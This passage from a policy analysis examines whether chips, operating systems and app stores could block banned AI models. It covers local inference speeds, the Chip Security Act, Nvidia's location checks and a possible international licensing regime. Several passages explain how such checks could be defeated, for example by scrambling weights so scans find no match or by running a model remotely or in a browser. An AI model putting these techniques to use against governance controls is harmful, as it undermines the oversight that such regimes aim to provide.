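The RigBase figures are not directly comparable with the others because they are for models that predict several tokens at once, which raises their speed. The dense model came close to its ceiling of 307 ÷ 27 ≈ 11 tokens a second. It also used more than 50 GB of the computer's 64 GB, leaving little for other programs.

The copy of Qwen3.8 Flash-Next in that test was an "uncensored" version that used up to 156 GB of memory, almost five times what an RTX 5090 has. It already runs on a computer with no separate graphics card, and an authority might particularly want to block models like it.

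### Phones

Cai and colleagues tested four Android phones with 16 GB of memory and Qualcomm chips. These chips contain a CPU, a GPU and a neural processing unit (NPU), which is built for AI. The table gives the best result from any tested program on a OnePlus 15, with 4-bit weights and 256 tokens of input or output.

| Processor | Reading a prompt, Qwen2.5-7B | Writing output, Qwen2.5-7B | Writing output, Llama 3.2 1B |
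|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | 59 tokens a second | 14 | 72 |
| GPU | 172 | 13 | 64 |
| NPU | 1,411 | 17 | 63 |

The NPU is far better at reading prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic. The speed of writing output depends mainly on how fast the processor can read memory, and the NPU reads only about 40 GB a second, compared with 57 to 60 for the other two. To reach the speeds in the table, the NPU had to round the model's intermediate results, which raised the larger model's prediction error (its perplexity) by about 20%. The speeds in the table are peak speeds, because the researchers cooled the phones before each test and turned off the screen and background services.

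Larger models can run on phones too. *EnerInfer* (2026) cites an earlier system, PowerInfer-2, that ran a model with 47 billion parameters at nearly 12 tokens a second. At 4 bits each, the model's weights would take up 23.5 GB, more than the memory of the phones in the table, so PowerInfer-2 keeps some of the weights in the phone's storage.

### Checks on CPUs and Macs

A CPU runs whatever program its owner gives it, and nothing marks a multiplication as part of a language model. Video editors, games and scientific programs use the same instructions. Some processors have special instructions for multiplying matrices, but a program can do the same work more slowly without them. Secure boot checks the firmware and the operating system, but not the files a program opens later.

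The operating system could scan for banned weights, as antivirus software scans for known viruses. The owner could avoid this by installing a different operating system or scrambling the weights. A program could combine every weight with a secret number and reverse the change just before using each piece, so a scan of the disk or memory would find no match. Scrambling would also get past a denylist on a graphics card that runs the user's own kernels.

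An allowlist would have to cover programs as well as models, because the CPU cannot distinguish weights from other data. The CPU would have to run only approved programs, and each of those programs would have to check its models. That would turn a general-purpose computer into something like a games console. Office workers might hardly notice, but programmers run new, unapproved code every day.

Apple is in a better position than PC makers to add a check, because it designs the chip, the firmware and the operating system. But the most convenient place for a check is the PCIe connection to a PC's graphics card, where firmware or an interlock could hash the weights as they cross. A Mac has no such transfer, because its CPU and GPU share memory and the GPU can use the weights as soon as they are loaded. A check in the GPU's firmware would have to find the weights in memory, and it wouldn't stop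 the CPU from using them. Apple also lets Mac owners lower the start-up security settings and install other operating systems.

Apple has little commercial reason to restrict models, since it advertises the Mac Studio as a way to run very large ones privately. Its new Core AI software lets developers put their own models into apps. Zhang and colleagues found that three popular programs for running models were installed on Macs hundreds of thousands of times a year. They also found 4,710 models on Hugging Face that volunteers had converted to Apple's format.

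### Signed apps and unsigned weights

Phones already restrict which programs people can run, and iPhones do so more tightly than Android phones. An iPhone normally runs only apps signed by Apple or by a developer registered with Apple. The signature covers the program but not files that the app downloads later, such as model weights.

The app stores' rules make the same distinction between programs and data. Apple's review guidelines have long barred apps from downloading code that changes what they do, and Google Play's policies bar apps from downloading executable code from elsewhere. A file of weights is data, so a developer can submit an app that runs language models, pass the review once, and let users load any compatible model. PocketPal AI, available for iPhone and Android, lets users download models from Hugging Face. Google Play also makes developers responsible for offensive material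 that their apps generate and requires a way for users to report it, but this rule doesn't restrict which weights an app loads.

People can also install apps without using the app stores. Android lets users install apps from other sources, and although every app must be signed, developers create their own signing keys. In August 2025 Google announced that developers would have to verify their identity before people could install their apps on most Android phones, starting in four countries in September 2026. This would help Google trace the developer of a harmful app but would not limit which models the app could open. An iPhone owner with a Mac can compile an open-source app and sign it with a free developer account, though the signature expires after seven days.

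Apple and Google could require apps to load only approved models. They could enforce this better than a graphics card maker, because they can reject an app before anyone installs it and remove it later. The operating system could also check each model file's hash before an app uses it. Reviewers would have to look for apps that scramble weights or hide them in other files, much as they look for hidden malware now.

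Even strict rules for apps would leave two gaps. Tsiatsikas and colleagues note that language models can run inside a web browser, using code from a web page that no store has reviewed. A phone can also use a model that runs on another computer. Viticci (2026), in *M5 Ultra Mac Studio Review*, describes using a personal assistant app on an iPhone while the model runs on a Mac Studio at home. The phone only sends and receives text, so a check for model weights on the phone would find none.

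A check in the NPU alone would have limited effect, because models can also run on the phone's CPU and GPU. On the OnePlus 15, the CPU wrote output almost as fast as the NPU with the larger model, and faster with the smaller one. Avoiding the NPU would mainly slow the reading of long prompts. At the speeds in the table, the CPU would take 68 seconds to read 4,000 tokens, the GPU 23 and the NPU about 3. Outside programs can also use the NPU. Most of the software that Cai and colleagues tested on it relies on Qualcomm's own kernels, but llama.cpp uses open-source ones that anyone can modify.

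### What still needs a graphics card

The best of these machines are already good enough for many tasks when they serve one person at a time. Viticci uses Qwen3.8 Flash-Next on an M5 Ultra for personal assistants and as a programming helper directed by a stronger cloud model. An RTX 5090 was faster on models that fit in its memory, and Viticci concedes that the best cloud models are better and often faster. Smaller Macs can run a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model well enough for ordinary conversation. A phone can do the same with a model of about 7 billion parameters, which is much less capable.

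Long prompts are harder, because reading them depends more on arithmetic speed than on memory speed. Willison describes an EXO Labs experiment that split the work between two machines in *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference*. The DGX Spark can do about 100 trillion operations a second, against 26 trillion for the Mac's older M3 Ultra chip, but the Mac reads memory three times as fast. Having the Spark read an 8,192-token prompt and the Mac write the answer was 2.8 times as fast as using the Mac alone. In a Tom's Hardware test of gpt-oss-120b with a context of about 33,000 tokens, Nvidia's GB10 finished well before Apple's M4 Max, although it wrote its answer more slowly.

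Newer Macs have narrowed that gap. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B took 19 to 25 seconds to read a 16,384-token prompt on the M4 Pro. Apple says the M5 Ultra reads prompts up to four times as fast as the M3 Ultra. RigBase lists a reading speed of 2,000 tokens a second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. At that speed, a 195,000-token prompt would still take more than a minute and a half.

Macs also handle many simultaneous requests poorly. A single coding agent can send 4 to 16 at a time, according to Zhang and colleagues. When the M5 Pro ran four requests at once, Qwen3.8-27B at 8 bits produced only 5 to 6 tokens a second across all four, counting the time spent reading prompts, and typically took 11 to 24 seconds to start answering. In a test with a tiny model, only one of the nine Mac programs more than doubled its output on both chat and agent tasks when the number of simultaneous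 requests rose from 1 to 16. Two programs designed for Nvidia hardware increased theirs four- to eightfold on the DGX Spark.

Image and video generation also depends mainly on arithmetic. Tom's Hardware had to change the number format before an image generator would run on the M4 Max. The Mac then took longer than AMD's Strix Halo, which was itself slow. Apple says its M5 chips are several times faster at this, but they are new and expensive.

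A control on graphics cards would therefore most affect people who want images, long-running agents or many conversations at once. Someone who only wanted answers from a banned model could do without a graphics card. An M5 Ultra generating 97 tokens a second all day would produce about 8.4 million tokens, enough for one person's questions but very little for a service with thousands of users.

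## Chipmakers inside and outside a licensing regime

A model check works only on chips whose makers build it in. Buyers who dislike the check can choose another maker's chips, so its reach depends on how many companies can make suitable chips and how many governments can get those companies to cooperate. So far, governments have mainly tried to control where chips go, and none is known to require chips to check which models they run.

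### Who makes suitable chips

Jon Peddie Research estimated that makers shipped 11.6 million desktop graphics cards in the second quarter of 2025. Nvidia had 94% of the market, AMD had nearly all the rest, and Intel had very little.

Nvidia's lead is smaller in data centres, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft design their own AI chips. These companies mostly use the chips themselves or rent them out, so a private person can use them only over the internet, and the cloud company can refuse to run a model without any control built into the chip. Early in 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's chips provided a little over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google's and Amazon's much of the rest.

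Huawei makes China's best-known AI chip, the Ascend, and Cambricon, Hygon and Moore Threads also make AI processors. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, the Ascend 910C can do about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, against 2,500 trillion for Nvidia's B200. Huawei compensates by linking 384 of the 910C chips into one system, which uses far more electricity than Nvidia's chips do for the same work.

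A home user running one conversation at a time needs memory more than arithmetic, and the gap between makers matters less for that user. The table lists the makers' published specifications. Its last column divides memory speed by 15 GB, the size of the model in the earlier examples.

| Product | Maker's country | Memory | Memory speed | Speed ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | US | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 119 tokens/s |
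| Apple M5 Ultra | US | up to 512 GB | 1,200 GB/s | 80 tokens/s |
| AMD RX 7900 XTX | US | 24 GB | 960 GB/s | 64 tokens/s |
| Intel Arc Pro B60 | US | 24 GB | 456 GB/s | 30 tokens/s |
| Moore Threads MTT S80 | China | 16 GB | 448 GB/s | 30 tokens/s |
| Huawei Atlas 300I Duo | China | 96 GB | 204 GB/s per chip | 14 tokens/s |

The MTT S80 would have almost no memory left for the conversation. Both Chinese products date from 2022, so the table probably understates what Chinese makers can offer now. The Huawei card has two chips with 48 GB each. It is meant for servers, but online sellers offered it for less than $2,000 in 2025. It runs dense models slowly, but a mixture-of-experts model that reads 1.5 GB per token, such as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, would have a ceiling of 136 tokens a second on it.

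Most AI programs used to rely on Nvidia's CUDA software, which tied their users to Nvidia chips. Much training and research still depends on it, but people running a finished model at home are only weakly tied to Nvidia. The program llama.cpp has code for chips from all six makers in the table, and the same GGUF file works on each. Someone whose Nvidia card blocked a model could load that file on another maker's card, though the model might run more slowly and the software might be harder to install.

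A US law on sales could reach four of the six makers. Those four supply almost all the home computers outside China that can run a large model. The law could not directly reach the other two makers, which are Chinese.

### The Chip Security Act

The American proposal closest to becoming law deals with smuggling. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) in May of that year, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. In June, Representative Huizenga offered a further text for the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It would give the Commerce Department a year to require that advanced AI chips sent to a foreign country, or moved within one, have a security mechanism that can show whether someone has diverted them. Commerce could accept any of these:

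- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- regular statements from a trusted company, normally an American one, that it still controls all its chips
- timed signals between the chip and a server at a known place
- another method, or a combination, that gives Commerce enough confidence.

The requirement would cover only products designed or marketed for data centres. It would leave out gaming cards, ordinary CPUs and every chip inside the United States. Commerce would not have to require a location check that needs new hardware, or anything that hinders a chip's function, such as a kill switch (a way to shut the chip down remotely). These clauses limit what the Act would order, but Commerce would keep the powers it already has under other export laws.

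None of the listed methods identifies the model a chip is running. The 2025 bill came slightly closer by directing Commerce to study "workload verification methods", without defining them, and ways to change how illicitly acquired chips work. The June 2026 text mentions neither, although a general clause on preventing unauthorised use would still allow Commerce to study them.

The Act would also take effect slowly. If Congress passed it this month, the first rule would be due by December 2027 and the first study of stronger mechanisms by December 2028. Commerce could then take until December 2030 to require them. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects to these dates and to the wording on audits. "Periodic" audits need not be random, so an owner could move chips before the inspectors arrived. The objection about audits is sound, since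 nuclear inspectors rely partly on short notice for the same reason.

By early December 2026 Congress was close to adding the Act to the defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) relays a Politico report that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had supported the chip bills for the first time. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) says he was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them. As of 4 December the final text was not public and the Act was not law.

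### What the industry says in public and in private

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2026) said in March that it could not support blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms", and argued that rushing them into law could undermine trust in American chips worldwide. In a joint letter, CCIA and other industry groups asked lawmakers to have NIST, the US standards agency, and the industry's engineers evaluate the technology before Congress required any of it.

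Nvidia is a member of the SIA, but Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips and cosponsored the Act, gave MIT Technology Review a different account of the company's view. According to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia's representatives responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. This is only Foster's account, but Nvidia's later conduct fits it. The conversation was about tracking, so it is not evidence that Nvidia thinks a model check is feasible.

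Reuters reported in 2025 that Foster planned rules to stop a chip from starting up without a proper export licence. Foster now intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the system would verify that licence before the chip could connect. The bill would provide a legal basis for something like Petrie's operating licences, which restrict who may use a chip, not which model it runs.

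### Nvidia's location check

On 30 November 2026, a day before House lawmakers questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the US that rent out its GPUs ("neoclouds") must use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips, and that the Commerce Department's export bureau uses the records in its audits. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about as many as one very large data centre can hold. It is free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

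The method does not use satellite navigation. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool relies on data from the servers and on communication delays. In the general form of this technique, a server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so

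greatest possible distance = round-trip time × 200,000 km/s ÷ 2.

A reply after one millisecond means the chip is at most 100 km away. An owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. Cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay, so the true distance is usually much shorter than the limit. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but not always enough to determine which side of a border a chip is on.

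The signature depends on the GPU's confidential computing features, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, and gaming cards lack these. This kind of check also needs a connection and an owner who has agreed to install the software. Two people told Reuters that Alphabet uses something similar on its own Tensor chips to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. In both cases the company or its customer wants to know where the chips are. Someone running a banned model at home would not want that, and the card's location would not reveal which model it was running.

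The announcement still marks a change, because Nvidia had opposed tighter controls. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Senator Jim Banks claimed that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against an earlier bill. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told the same hearing that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Nvidia moved when Congress was about to act and the company's access to foreign markets was at stake. A demand for model checks on consumer cards would probably need similar pressure to succeed.

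### China's objections and Nvidia's position on kill switches

On 31 July 2025, before any law required tracking features in chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its products had backdoors.

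A few days later David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, wrote on the company's blog that its GPUs have no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them. He argued that a permanent control in the hardware would give hackers and hostile states a single flaw to exploit, and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. He accepted optional software that the user controls, such as a feature for finding a lost phone.

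Nvidia kept to that distinction when it introduced Fleet Intelligence as optional software in December 2025. The new rule weakens it, because a neocloud that wants Nvidia's chips must now install the software. But the software reports on chips and doesn't switch them off. An operating licence would directly contradict the company's position, because the chip would stop working if the issuer refused to renew the licence. A model check would also contradict it, to a lesser degree, because someone other than the owner would decide what the hardware may do.

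A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) pointed out that a Chinese data centre could block outside connections, so a remote shutdown feature would either do nothing or disable the chip whenever it lost contact. The second behaviour, which Petrie chose for the embedded off-switch, is the one a foreign government has most reason to fear.

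### Whether buyers would move to ungoverned chips

Chinese buyers have moved away from Nvidia, though tracking is only one possible reason. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that China's internet regulator had told large companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's newer chips. The following month Huang said Nvidia's share of China's advanced AI chip market had fallen from 95% to zero. American export bans, Beijing's wish to help its own chipmakers and worries about security all tended to reduce Nvidia's sales, and nobody has separated their effects. Nvidia still sells less advanced chips in China, and Faisal reports that these brought in $2.4 billion in the company's latest quarter.

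Opponents of the Chip Security Act expect the same to happen elsewhere. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, an opinion piece, argues that the Act would raise doubts about the reliability of American AI products and drive away countries the US should be winning over. It proposes giving the Commerce Department's export bureau more money and staff instead. Huawei could use doubts about American products in its advertising even if a tracking feature were harmless.

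Supporters answer that trustworthy tracking could make American chips easier to buy. The original Senate bill envisaged larger and faster shipments to partner countries once their chips had security mechanisms, and the June text directs Commerce to recommend such changes. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, a June 2026 news story, reports that several companies signed a letter backing the bill. One of them, GeoComply, has a commercial interest because its business is built on verifying location.

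Smuggling also suggests that many buyers don't regard other chips as good substitutes for Nvidia's. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes a case in which the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels from one machine to another. People who take such risks for Nvidia's chips would probably accept a location check if it let them get the chips legally.

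That argument applies poorly to a model check. A cloud company benefits from proving where its chips are, but the owner of a graphics card gains nothing when it refuses to run certain models. Most gamers might not care. If makers sold ten million governed cards a year and the check led 1% of buyers to choose an ungoverned card, the makers would lose 100,000 sales. They could afford that loss, but those buyers would include many of the people the rule was meant to stop, so the control could fail even while sales stayed healthy.

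An outright export ban pushes buyers toward foreign chips more than any check does, because it leaves them no American option. The AI Overwatch Act, another of the three bills due to join the defence package, would keep Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips out of China for at least 18 months. It would deny Chinese companies computing power in the short term and guarantee customers to Huawei and its competitors. To guard against losing the market, the Chip Security Act would let Commerce waive its requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, they harmed national security, and other export powers had failed to deal with a large volume of foreign chips not covered by the rules.

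### Why manufacturing is the main lever

Many companies have designed AI chips, but far fewer can manufacture them. TSMC in Taiwan makes the leading chips for Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Google. The most advanced production needs machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of the fast stacked memory in data-centre GPUs.

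A government with influence over chip factories can restrict a chip designer that ignores its laws. The US did this to Huawei in 2020 by extending its export rules to foreign factories that used American technology, after which TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips. In principle, a licensing regime could work the same way, with factories refusing to produce any AI chip that lacked the agreed check. Restricted companies can still get chips, however. TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese design firm Sophgo in 2024, after a chip TSMC had made turned up in one of Huawei's AI processors.

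Congress is trying to preserve American leverage through the MATCH Act, the third bill in the defence package. It would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron, and give partner governments 150 days to align their own controls. An earlier draft would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators have softened this to a requirement for American permission. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year, which explains some of the resistance to the bill.

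How long Western control over chip manufacturing matters depends on the kind of chip. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Until then Chinese factories can make advanced chips with older machines, but in smaller numbers and at higher cost. Western control could therefore matter until about the end of the decade for training the largest models, which takes tens of thousands of the best chips.

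Hardware controls are already a weak way to restrict models run at home, since an ordinary desktop processor can run a 15 GB model at about reading speed. The RTX 30 cards that many people still use came from a Samsung production line that was not the most advanced even in 2020, and China's largest memory maker, CXMT, sells ordinary DDR5 memory. A factory would not need EUV machines to make a chip that could run such a model, so controls on EUV would not prevent its production.

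### What an agreement would have to include

The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could together bring most of the supply of advanced chips under a licensing regime. China would have to join for the regime to cover consumer chips for long. It would also have to accept rules about its own companies' models, which make up a large share of the models people download.

A licensing regime would first have to define which chips it covers. Present export rules rely mainly on arithmetic speed. Nvidia cut the AI arithmetic speed of the RTX 5090D, but the chip can still hold and run the same models as the standard RTX 5090. A rule about home inference would therefore also need limits on memory capacity and memory speed. Limits low enough to catch every computer that can run the 15 GB model would cover ordinary PCs and Macs, and the governments would need matching rules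 for CPUs, while any higher limits would exempt some of those computers.

The governments would also have to agree on who approves or bans a model. The flexHEG proposal's k-of-n signatures, which require approval from a set number of keyholders, could divide that power, but someone still has to choose the number. Beijing already makes companies register public chatbots before release, so it probably objects less to controlling models than to American influence over which ones are allowed. Washington would be just as unwilling to let Chinese officials decide what American computers may run. Two separate lists would avoid the dispute, but a model banned in one country would then run on cards from the other, and those cards are small enough to mail across the border.

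Each side would need evidence that the other's chips enforced the rules. That means taking apart chips chosen at random, reading the design of the component that does the checking, and getting access to factories to compare the number of chips made with the number declared. Customs officers would need a way to recognise ungoverned cards, including used ones and newly made copies of old designs. The treaty would also have to say what happens when a member withdraws, since a country that depended on another's signatures could have its computers stop working during a crisis.

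A chipmaker would profit from cheating, because if all the others sold restricted cards, it would have the customers who wanted unrestricted ones to itself. To prevent this, its government would have to give up those sales and trust that every other government was doing the same.
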